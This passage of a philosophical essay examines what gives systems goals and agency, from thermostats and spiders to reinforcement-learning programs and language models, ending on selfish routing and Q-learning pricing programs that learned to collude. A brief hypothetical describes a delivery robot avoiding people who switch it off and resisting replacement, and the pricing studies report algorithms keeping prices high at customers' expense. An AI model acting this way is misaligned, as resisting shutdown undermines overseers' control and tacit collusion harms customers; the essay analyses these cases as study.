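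Bedau looked for a version of this requirement that would exclude the marble and similar systems. If two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band has a goal, because gravity affects it and temperature changes the band's length. If two independent forces must restore the system, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies, because gravity and the magnet both pull it back. If the correction must be independent of the disturbance, the thermostat fails too, because it works by matching its correction to the disturbance. Nagel's final answer was that the match must come from the system's structure and not just from laws of nature. Bedau replied that the marble's return also depends on structure, because the marble would no longer return if somebody smashed the bowl.

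The two cases still differ, because cutting the thermostat's wire leaves a working heater that no longer responds to the temperature, whereas smashing the bowl removes the correcting force altogether. Nagel could require a correcting part that still works when disconnected. But a pond would pass this revised test if a log lodged across its outlet floated up to let more water out whenever the pond rose. If the log jammed, the outlet would still drain the pond but would no longer respond to its level, and few people would say that the pond has a goal.

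### Goals that are never reached

A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up. It seems to have a goal, but it can't be guided by signals from a stream that no longer exists. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a related problem using the example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat's behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also fits other goals.

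An obvious answer is that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, but Scheffler pointed out that it would also go after a bowl of cream. Tugby adds a case in which the cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon as soon as one came out. The cat would then ignore the mouse, so the test would wrongly imply that it wasn't waiting for one. Saying that the cat would catch the mouse unless something interfered doesn't solve the problem, because nobody could list everything that might interfere. And if "interfere" just means "stop the cat from catching the mouse", the statement is true of any cat, whatever it is waiting for.

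Tugby suggests that being directed at a goal is a real power of a system, comparable to fragility. A cat can be directed at mice without ever catching one, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. This view allows for a system that fails to reach its goal, but it doesn't help an observer tell whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or for cream.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks a system's behaviour leaves its goal too uncertain and recommends looking inside the system. His most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. Such a state need not be conscious. The thermostat's setting seems to be a simple example, since it stays at 20 even on nights when the room never reaches that temperature. Neither the bowl nor the pond contains such a state. Tugby doubts that simple systems literally represent anything,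 and Okasha acknowledges that the account is harder to apply to a tadpole, whose genes would have to represent a frog.

Okasha concludes that if no such inner feature unites these cases, people may be projecting goals onto things that merely look purposeful. He describes *Portia* spiders, which hunt by taking detours that put their prey out of sight. They appear to plan the route, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision.

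A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on the strengths of many adjustable connections. Unlike a thermostat, it has no labelled setting that anyone can read, which is a reason to consider how it came to behave as it does.

### What selection makes a thing for

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) quotes his two conditions, that X is there because it does Z and that Z is a consequence of X's being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the idea in terms of natural selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because hearts became common by pumping blood and so keeping earlier animals alive.

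On this account, a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. The account also excludes the marble, because marbles do not roll downhill as a result of earlier marbles having succeeded by doing so.

The function of a behaviour can differ from the goal it tracks. Wright's example was plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with lamps can show that they are keeping the light around them constant. Wright thought the function of this movement was to keep their oxygen supply steady, but Okasha corrects the biology and suggests it is probably something like avoiding predators. In either case, a lamp in the wrong place could lead the plankton to their goal while preventing the movement from serving its function.

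The philosopher Christopher Boorse described a difficult case for Wright's definition. A gas hose leaks, and the leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is there because it poisons people, and the poisoning is a consequence of the leak, so under Wright's definition, poisoning people is the leak's function.

Requiring natural selection would exclude the leak, since leaks don't reproduce, but it would also exclude things that do seem to have functions. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, and Boorse thought digging was one of the flippers' functions whether or not selection had originally favoured them for it. The requirement would also exclude computer programs that acquired their behaviour through training.

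### Does training give a program a goal?

The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can give things functions. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) applies this idea to machines. During training, the training procedure preserves or changes a program's connections in response to feedback on its outputs. A connection that survives because of its effects has the function of producing those effects.

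Butlin's first example is AlexNet, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its developers trained it on labelled pictures by adjusting its connections to make the correct label more likely. Some of its internal patterns therefore have the function of producing the label "panda" when the picture shows a panda. But Butlin denies that AlexNet has a goal. Its answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next, so it could not learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow.

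His contrasting example learned to play Atari video games from the score. It used a method called Q-learning, which estimates how much total reward will follow from each action in each situation. After each action the program adjusts its estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the current estimate for action *a* in situation *s*. *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards.

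Suppose a program playing a game can collect 1 point and end the game, or open a door for no points and find 10 points behind it. Let *γ* be 0.9, let every estimate start at zero, and let the program correct each error in full. The first time it opens the door, the error is zero, so its estimate for opening the door stays at zero. When it then collects the points behind the door, its estimate for collecting them rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 9. Its estimate for taking the single point is at most 1, so it now opens the door because of where the door leads, even though opening it scores nothing.

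For Butlin, a system has a goal if it was shaped by a learning process that takes account of what the system's outputs lead to and promotes some form of reward over a whole series of actions. He treats such systems as agents in a minimal sense. On this account, a thermostat has a function but no goal, because it has never learned anything.

Butlin's account gives one way to establish what a pricing program's behaviour is for. If the program learned only which price had earned the most in a single round, it would be like a gambler choosing among slot machines. Butlin doesn't attribute goals to such programs, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. If the program learned to keep its price high because a cut today leads rivals to cut theirs tomorrow, it would have the goal of making more profit over time. Harm to customers would be a side effect, unless taking their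 money counts as harming them.

The language models in Lee's artificial market are harder to classify. Developers first train such models to predict the next word of existing text. This gives them no goals by Butlin's test, because their predictions do not change the text. Developers may then apply reinforcement learning, which also trained the Atari program. They used it to train InstructGPT, an early model, to produce responses that people would rate highly. Such training could give a model a goal, but the goal would concern ratings, not the profit of a firm that appears only in the model's instructions. An account like Okasha's might handle this case better if something inside the model represents the firm's profit as the result to bring about.

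Butlin's account also implies that two programs can behave identically even though only one has a goal, which many people will find strange. Suppose engineers record what a pricing program with a goal does in every situation, then train a second program on the recordings, as AlexNet was trained on labelled images. The second program would set the same prices, but Butlin says it would not have a goal. He accepts this because he thinks an output's purpose depends on why the system came to produce it. The difference matters to someone explaining the prices, but it doesn't affect what customers pay.

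### Guidance from outside

The philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea argue in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (2023) that a system is goal-directed when a larger physical structure around it, which they call a field, guides it. For example, a sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched follows the earth's magnetic field. The field is present wherever the turtle strays, so the turtle can correct its course.

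The dung beetle is an especially good example of goal-directed behaviour guided by something outside the animal. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung has to move directly away from the pile, or other beetles may steal the ball. Beetles that could see the Milky Way walked in straight lines, but they became disoriented when researchers fitted them with small shields that blocked their view of the night sky. A study of only the beetle's nerves and muscles would miss the Milky Way's role in guiding it.

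Fields explain how a system can recover from errors, but not always which goal it has. *Field goals* gives the example of a driverless car guided to its destination by satellite signals. The same signals help every car in the city find its position, but two cars side by side may be going to different places because their passengers entered different addresses. Similarly, the air in a room affects the thermostat's sensor but does not determine its setting.

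Babcock and McShea accept that the marble in the bowl and rain running down the banks of a lake are both goal-directed. They think goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that the marble has it only minimally. To the objection that their idea of a field covers too much, they reply that it covers no more than the idea of a mechanism, which philosophers of science use freely. But those philosophers don't use "mechanism" to separate things that have goals from things that don't. Nagel's worry about a concept that applies to almost everything remains unless degrees of goal-directedness can separate a turtle from a raindrop.

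Babcock and McShea test their theory on caribou, which migrate partly to get away from mosquitoes. The field in this case is the mosquito population. The mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic together weigh about 96 million pounds at their summer peak, and they can take 300 millilitres of blood from one caribou in a day. Babcock and McShea argue that a herd moves towards places with fewer mosquitoes much as a cell in an embryo moves along a chemical gradient. That is a reasonable description of the herd's movements, but it also shows that almost any large surrounding thing that varies from place to place could be a field under this theory.

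A market might then count as a field for a pricing program. The program would not necessarily direct itself, because *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) distinguishes goal-directedness from self-directedness. Elsewhere, McShea and Babcock question any sharp division between systems that can seek or prefer things and those that can't.

### Having a goal and having interests

Bedau thinks a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl has no goal, because its return does nobody any good. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, or a builder used them to check whether a floor was level, the marble would obey the same physical laws, but its movements would benefit the animal or the builder. Bedau would then count the marble as part of a goal-directed system.

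The beneficiary need not be the system itself, since a steam engine's governor benefits the people who use the engine. Even so, Bedau's condition seems too strict for individual cases. A torpedo left over from a war might home in on an abandoned ship. Hitting the ship would benefit nobody, but the torpedo would still be steering towards it. Bedau could answer that torpedoes usually benefit the people who fire them, but we can identify this one's target without knowing that.

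Bedau also says that for something to be good for a thing, it must promote that thing's own interests, which do not depend on the value anyone else places on the thing. Water is good for a plant, although the plant presumably has no attitude to water. The whirlpool in an emptying bath also needs water to keep going, but the water isn't good for the whirlpool. So a thing can depend on something for its existence without having an interest in it. Bedau relies on most people agreeing that plants have interests and whirlpools do not, and he says that only a theory of value could explain why.

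Another approach is to look for standards within the organism. Infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place often reach there again after watching somebody hide it in another. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, explain this error as a lack of coordination among the infant's own goals and patterns of movement, without appealing to evolutionary history. A torpedo with a single target has no other goals that its steering could conflict with. A machine with several goals might make errors of this kind, but that would not show that the errors were bad for the machine.

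A torpedo plausibly has a goal but no interests. It destroys itself when it hits its target, so if reaching its goal were good for it, destroying itself would be too. More plausibly, its success is good or bad only for people.

Behaviour is self-serving if it benefits the thing that does it, so only something with interests can be self-serving in the full sense. Selfishness by effect requires less. Suppose two cleaning robots share a charger, and one stays on it until its battery is full while the other runs flat. Measured in hours of operation, the first robot gains at the other's expense, compared with a robot that leaves at half charge. It is therefore selfish by effect, and its goal concerns its own state. But the extra hours may benefit only the person whose floor it cleans. If so, its behaviour is not self-serving in the full sense.

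The pricing program is further from being self-serving than the robot. If it has a goal, that goal is its owner's profit. It could keep setting the same prices even if its owner were about to replace it with a cheaper program.

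## What turns a goal-directed system into an agent?

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and so does a person who puts another log on the fire whenever the room cools. Both have a goal in the thin sense, but most people would say that only the person is acting. Philosophers disagree about what the thermostat lacks.

A system can be called selfish for its effects whether or not it is an agent. But it can have a selfish motive only if it is an agent, because a motive is a reason for doing something, and only an agent does things in the full sense.

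### Acting on an intention

People are not always agents in what their bodies do. Someone who sneezes or thrashes in a seizure has done something in a weak sense, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the person is usually passive.

The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that an event is a person's action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose a man opened a window to cool a room and let in a wasp. He intended to open the window but not to let in a wasp. Because these are two descriptions of one event, letting in the wasp was also his action. If he had tripped and knocked the window open, he would not have intended the event under any description, so it would not have been his action.

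The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard theory that explains intentional action by its causes. For example, when a man opens a window, his movement is intentional because it was caused by his desire for cooler air and his belief that opening the window would let it in. On this theory, a heart has the function of pumping blood but performs no actions, because it has no beliefs or desires.

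In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) requires an intentional agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. List thinks some robots and firms meet these conditions. But a thermostat has a sensor reading, a setting and a switch, which could be said to meet all three. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to say what more a belief or a desire requires.

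Causation by the right mental states may not be enough either. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and realises that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement that satisfies the desire, but he did not let go on purpose.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories from such cases and start from control, which the climber has lost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, several defenders of the standard theory reply that it can explain control too. They could say that an intention has to steer a movement as well as start it, and the climber's desire did not steer his fingers. This deals with the climber, but it makes control essential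 to action, and thermostats and spiders also control things.

### Frankfurt's spider

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that control does not require intention. When a spider walks across a table, it moves its own legs. If somebody tied strings to the legs and pulled them, the legs might move in the same way, but the spider would not be walking. Frankfurt thought the same contrast holds between a person who raises an arm and a person whose arm somebody else lifts. If spiders have no intentions, intentions cannot explain the contrast.

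He explained it by guidance instead. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and so do nothing. The car is still under the driver's guidance, because the driver would brake or steer if something went wrong.

A thermostat is also set up to correct errors, so Frankfurt needed the further condition that the whole creature must guide an action. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen. This serves a purpose, but it is not an action, because a mechanism inside the person guides it rather than the person as a whole.

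One reply is that spiders may have intentions after all, a possibility that the lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raise. The *Portia* spider's detours look planned, although the experiments Okasha describes suggest that it follows a simple rule. Frankfurt could answer by choosing a simpler animal, but it is easier to doubt that a simpler animal acts at all.

It is also hard to say whether a whole creature is guiding its behaviour or only a part of it is. Philosophers have since used guidance to explain habitual and automatic actions, such as changing gear without thinking. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems in these accounts and recommends going back to another of Frankfurt's claims, that actions and mere bodily movements are different in kind.

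Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, tries to distinguish agency from other activity in very simple organisms. On his view, behaviour is the organism's own if it serves the whole organism and comes from its central capacities for behaviour. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs in coordination. Burge counts this as primitive agency, although he does not think that paramecia have beliefs or perceptions. His account treats an animal's swimming as its own behaviour, but not its heartbeat. It is less clear what makes a capacity "central" in an organism without a nervous system.

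### Systems that keep themselves going

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) looks for agency in how a system maintains itself. It sets three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system separates itself from its surroundings. A living cell does this by building and repairing its own membrane. People decide what belongs to a clock, even though its parts are joined together, and a desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that some things must define their own boundaries, because if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another, and so on without end.

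Asymmetry means that the system is the source of its activity and is not just acted on by outside forces. Spending energy is a poor test of this. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind, but it controls its flight with slight wing movements, and gliding still seems to be something the bird does. A tremor uses the body's own energy, but it is produced by a local mechanism, not by the person as a whole.

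Normativity means that the system regulates its activity according to norms. A minimal agent's norms come from its need to keep itself going. A bacterium that swims away from food is making a mistake whatever anybody thinks of it, because it will starve. But a thermostat that lets a room freeze has failed only by its users' standards. Barandiaran and Rama likewise base an organism's norms on self-maintenance, while other philosophers base them on the history of selection.

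Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a self-maintaining organisation that helps to sustain itself by adjusting how it interacts with its environment. Even a very simple cell-like system could qualify. The definition does not mention life, and Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that it can apply to groups and to combinations of people and machines. Tomczyk also argues that the intention-based account cannot show that these are autonomous agents.

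This account explains why agents often have interests, since an agent's activity affects whether it survives. It is less good at explaining behaviour that does not sustain the agent. A Pacific salmon swimming upriver to spawn is plainly acting, even though it dies afterwards. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the salmon is an agent because it has fed and protected itself all its life, and that an agent can also do things that kill it. That is reasonable, but then we can use self-maintenance only to identify agents, not to tell which of their movements are actions.

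### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. When we take the physical stance, we work from the laws of physics and the thing's material make-up. When we take the design stance, we rely on what the thing is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we have set. When we take the intentional stance, we treat the thing as having beliefs and desires and assume that it will act rationally on them.

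A chess player can predict that a computer program will move its threatened queen by assuming that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat. The player can do this even though they cannot follow the currents in the computer's chips and may know nothing about the program's code. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is just being predictable in this way, reliably and in many situations.

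An obvious objection is that this admits too much, since we could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. But as Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices*, that desire would not tell us why a thrown stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a closer case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, it starts heating" is about as simple a description as "it tries to keep the room near the setting". Dennett accepted the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

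*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) discusses a deeper version of the objection, which is that Dennett makes agency depend on the observer. Dennett answered this in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", where he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail, whether or not anyone notices it. Suppose 1,000 lights alternate between red and green, except for ten that are the wrong colour. "They alternate, apart from these ten" is much shorter than a list of 1,000 colours, and it describes the lights, not the person looking at them.

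Beliefs and desires can shorten descriptions of behaviour in the same way. A woman who wants milk might walk to the shop, take the bus or borrow some from a neighbour. An observer who knew only physics might predict every movement she made, but would miss that she would have got milk some other way if the shop had been closed.

This is a good answer to the objection that the observer invents the pattern. It does not exclude the thermostat, but Dennett saw no need for a sharp line. He also accepted that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict a person's behaviour equally well, and that there might then be no further fact about which set the person really had.

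List suggests a different fix, which is to treat successful prediction as evidence of agency rather than as its definition. On this view, a system could be easy to predict from the intentional stance and still not be an agent, just as someone can hold a driving licence, which is good evidence of being able to drive, and have forgotten how. This fits the way most people think about minds, but anyone who adopts it still has to say what agency is.

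### Comparing two explanations of a path

Orseau and colleagues expressed the intentional stance as a calculation. They moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two kinds of explanation for its path. In a "device" explanation, the triangle reacts to whatever is in front of it and to its last move. In an "agent" explanation, it tries to reach one of the balloons, perhaps making some mistakes. They started with equal odds on the two explanations and used Bayes' rule to shift the odds towards whichever made the path more probable.

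When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation made its path about 940 times as probable as the device explanation did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation made its path more than 200 million times as probable as the agent explanation did. The agent explanation still fit better when a triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions would have been unlikely to get the triangle there.

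These results depend on which goals the observer considers. A guard who walks round and round a building has a goal, but it is to patrol rather than to reach a balloon. If Orseau and colleagues had included patrolling among the possible goals, the circling triangle would have looked more like an agent. They accept that the answer is subjective in that it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

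### Would it have acted differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a profitable price, by contrast, would probably choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

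They illustrate this with a mouse that stands between two squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter swaps the two probabilities for the cheese and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Going left now gives the better chance. A mouse that switches to the left passes the test, and one that keeps going right fails it.

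A thermostat also fails, because it would go on switching the heater on in cold weather even if somebody had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The finished program is usually fixed and would not adapt to such a change, but training with the change in place would have produced a different program.

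A simple system gets much of its apparent purpose from whatever made it. A thermostat and its designers, considered together, may pass the test for agency only because the designers are agents, so passing it together does not make the thermostat any more of an agent.

### Measuring how goal-directed a mouse is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

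In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To measure how strongly the mouse is directed at cheese, we first need to know how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave. Such a mouse might be more or less competent, so they consider every level of success. For each level they choose the most random ("maximum entropy") behaviour that would achieve it, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse.

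In this case, each model simply gives a probability that the mouse will go towards the cheese. The best model gives a probability of 0.8. To score its predictions, we take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever the mouse did, and average the results:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A model that assumes random movement gives each direction a probability of 0.5 and scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score zero.

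A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative.

The score also depends on which outcome we choose. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time, so it scores zero for getting the cheese, but it scores 0.69 for turning left. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way has the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. The measure is informative only if we choose an outcome beyond the behaviour itself.

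The easier a goal is to reach, the less evidence reaching it provides that a system was aiming at it. In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues tested a program that moved around a grid as well as possible. When they enlarged its target from one square to four, its score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more ways of moving would now reach the target.

### Applying the tests to language models

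Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little, for the same reason that saying the left-turning mouse aims to turn left tells us little. A researcher could instead choose an outcome outside the text, such as the profit of a firm whose prices the model sets. The method does not work from records alone, so the researcher would also have to try other ways of setting prices in the same market, which an artificial market like Lee's would make possible.

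Instructions complicate the measurement because a model that tries to raise whichever its owner asks for, profit or market share, may look only weakly directed at either. MacDermott and colleagues recommend counting the instruction as part of the outcome, so that the researcher measures how far the model does what it is told. A high score would then be evidence that the model follows instructions, not that it pursues profit for its own sake.

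A language model may pass Kenton's test, even though training fixes the strengths of its connections. When a user tells it in ordinary words that customers have become more sensitive to price, it may lower its price in response. It passes if it adapts in this way to many such changes without retraining. On this test, it would then be closer to the firm than to the thermostat, which fails.

List argues that we have good reasons to treat many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, because describing only their low-level algorithms would leave out what they can do. He acknowledges a lively debate about whether they really have such states. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) looks instead at how a system's components process information and interact. It distinguishes three levels of processing and reserves genuine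 agency for systems capable of the highest. MacDermott and colleagues also think looking inside a system could help, since two programs that behave alike in one environment may behave differently in another.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that judging whether a system is an agent first requires a set of choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from conditions close to Barandiaran's and argue that applying each one requires such a choice.

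To decide whether a system is an agent, one has to choose where its boundary lies, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. When a blind man feels his way with a stick, the stick could be part of him or part of his surroundings. If anything can count as a goal, a broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A working thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes but never changes the rule that connects the two, so whether it adapts depends on whether we look at its output or its rule.

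Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that their test depends on which variables a researcher includes. MacDermott and colleagues add that a researcher can describe the same mouse with or without separate variables for the rules that govern it, and that the test finds an agent in only one of the descriptions.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* objects that Abel's view makes agency depend on the observer's perspective rather than being an objective feature of a system. *Agency in Physics* (2020) accepts a similar conclusion. Physicists often speak of an agent who compresses a gas with a piston, but wind that pushes air down a mountainside also compresses it. On this second paper's view, calling something the agent means leaving its own physical causes out of the account.

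Something can depend on a reference frame and still be objective. A train passenger may be stationary relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but two people who agree on the frame will agree on the speed. The choice of frame is a more serious problem. Abel and colleagues consider it arbitrary, and say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

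Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that the choice of boundary is always arbitrary, because a cell makes its own. This is convincing for cells, but less so for a program that runs on several computers at once. For artefacts, our question can often guide the choice. We can leave out a thermostat's designers when explaining why a room is at 20 degrees, but we have to include them to explain why thermostats turn heaters on in cold weather and not in hot.

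### Five cases

Whether a market counts as an agent can depend on how we describe it. Suppose strawberries sell for £2 a box, and buyers then start to want more boxes than the growers have. The price rises until the number of boxes people want matches the number for sale. In the thin sense, the market has the goal of matching supply and demand. If we describe it with a single variable for the price, it may also pass Kenton's test, since the price would have settled elsewhere if buyers had responded to it differently. If we include the buyers and growers separately, they are the ones who adapt, and the market is only the result of their behaviour.

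In his version of the intentional stance, List favours the more detailed description. He argues that an unorganised collection, such as the pedestrians on a street, is not an agent, because treating it as an agent would explain nothing that its members' behaviour does not. An ordinary market seems similar, since the traders' aims explain the price.

A heart pumps harder when more blood returns to it, but it is part of a creature. A bacterium sustains itself by swimming towards food. If the food became poisonous, a single bacterium would probably still swim towards it, although its descendants might evolve to avoid it. A chess program reaches checkmate against many different defences. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, a program with the old rules built in would still try to give checkmate.

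All five have goals in the thin sense. Under the accounts based on intention, guidance and self-maintenance, and under Kenton's test, a thing can have such a goal without being an agent. Dennett's account does not sharply separate having goals from being an agent, because treating something as having goals is already part of treating it as an agent. MacDermott's measure is not in the table because it gives a degree of goal-directedness and does not determine whether something is an agent.

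| | Intention | Guidance by the whole creature | Self-maintenance | Intentional stance | Would it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heart** | No | No, it is only a part | No | No, its function predicts enough | Only together with its evolution |
| **Thermostat** | No, unless its setting counts as a desire | No | No | Borderline | Only together with its designers |
| **Bacterium** | No | Plausibly | Yes | Weakly | Probably only together with its evolution |
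| **Chess program** | Disputed | No, it is not a creature | No | Yes | Only together with its design or training |
| **Market** | No | No | Probably not | No, the traders' aims predict enough | Depends on the variables chosen |

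## Can an optimising algorithm be selfish?

Engineers usually give an optimising algorithm an explicit objective, such as profit, travel time or points in a game. Whether the algorithm could be selfish depends partly on whose gain that objective measures.

Suppose a ticket agency runs a program that buys every seat for a concert within seconds and resells them at twice the price. The program is designed to maximise the agency's profit and keeps none of the money itself. It is like a clerk on a fixed salary who overcharges customers on the agency's behalf. The clerk may be ruthless but isn't selfish, since the extra money goes to the agency.

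Other objectives measure something about the program itself. The Atari program learned from its own score, and a program in a racing game might learn to ram its rival because this improves its finishing position. Ramming is selfish by effect if we measure the effect by places in the race. But it benefits the program only if finishing first is good for the program, and that seems no better for it than hitting a ship is for a torpedo.

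A program might also act to keep itself running. A delivery robot could learn to avoid people who switch it off, because it delivers no parcels while it is off. Staying on would then be only a means to delivering parcels, and the robot would have no reason to resist being replaced by a better one. A robot that still resisted would be treating staying on as an end in itself. This would make it more like a self-interested person, although it would not be selfish unless its survival left somebody else worse off.

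### Selfish routing

Computer scientists call routing selfish when each driver or data packet takes whichever route is quickest for itself. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) traces the idea that this can be inefficient to a 1920 work by the economist Arthur Pigou.

In Pigou's example, two roads connect a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The time on the narrow road, in hours, equals the fraction of drivers using it, so it takes half an hour if half the drivers choose it and 1 hour if they all do. The narrow road is never slower, so drivers who minimise their own time all take it, and the average journey lasts 1 hour.

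If only a fraction *x* of the drivers took the narrow road, the average would be

*x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1 = 1 − *x* + *x*²

The average travel time is lowest when *x* is 1/2, where it equals 0.75 hours. Half the drivers would still take 1 hour, the other half would take 30 minutes, and nobody would be worse off than when they all took the narrow road. But the arrangement would not last if drivers could choose, because anyone on the wide road could save time by switching.

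The ratio of the two averages, 1/0.75 = 4/3, is the price of anarchy. According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that this ratio can't exceed 4/3 in any network where the time on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. Without that condition, the ratio has no upper limit, as *Resource Augmentation* (2020) explains. If the time on the narrow road were the tenth power of the fraction of drivers using it, selfish drivers would still average an hour, but the best arrangement would average about 17 minutes.

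If 98 of 100 drivers are already on the narrow road and another joins them, her journey takes 36 seconds less than it would on the wide road. She also delays each of the 98 others by 36 seconds, a total of nearly 59 minutes. She is selfish by effect, measured in travel time and compared with taking the wide road. Joining only ten drivers on the narrow road would also have been selfish by effect, but it would have saved her 53 minutes and delayed the others by six minutes in total.

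This calculation doesn't depend on why she is driving. She may be a surgeon hurrying to a patient, or she may not realise that she is delaying anyone. Computer scientists use "selfish" here to describe only each driver's objective, which is to minimise their own travel time, so routing can be selfish even when nobody loses. If both roads took a fixed time, for example, no driver would affect another, but the routing would still be selfish.

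A single navigation program could direct all 100 cars with the same objective. If it finds each user the quickest route, it produces selfish routing, although it makes no journey itself. If its designers made it minimise the average journey time instead, it would send half the cars down the wide road, and some of those drivers might switch to a rival program.

### Programs that learned to charge high prices

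Pricing programs can benefit one group while harming people outside it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which two firms each let a program set their price. The programs used Q-learning, the method behind the Atari program, with profit as the reward.

Each program could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price of 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of 1.93. Its only inputs were the two prices from the previous round and its own profits. It chose at random at first and experimented less over time. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to coordinate. Calvano and colleagues ran the programs until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds.

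The programs settled on high prices. Depending on the learning settings, they captured between 70 and 90 per cent of the profit a monopoly would earn above the competitive level. In the setting Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the figure was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the experiment in another programming language and confirmed the 70 to 90 per cent range.

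High prices alone do not prove that the programs were colluding. A program might keep its price high because its rival rewards high prices and punishes cuts, or because it has not found a profitable cut. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that economists call the first case "genuine" collusion and the second "spurious".

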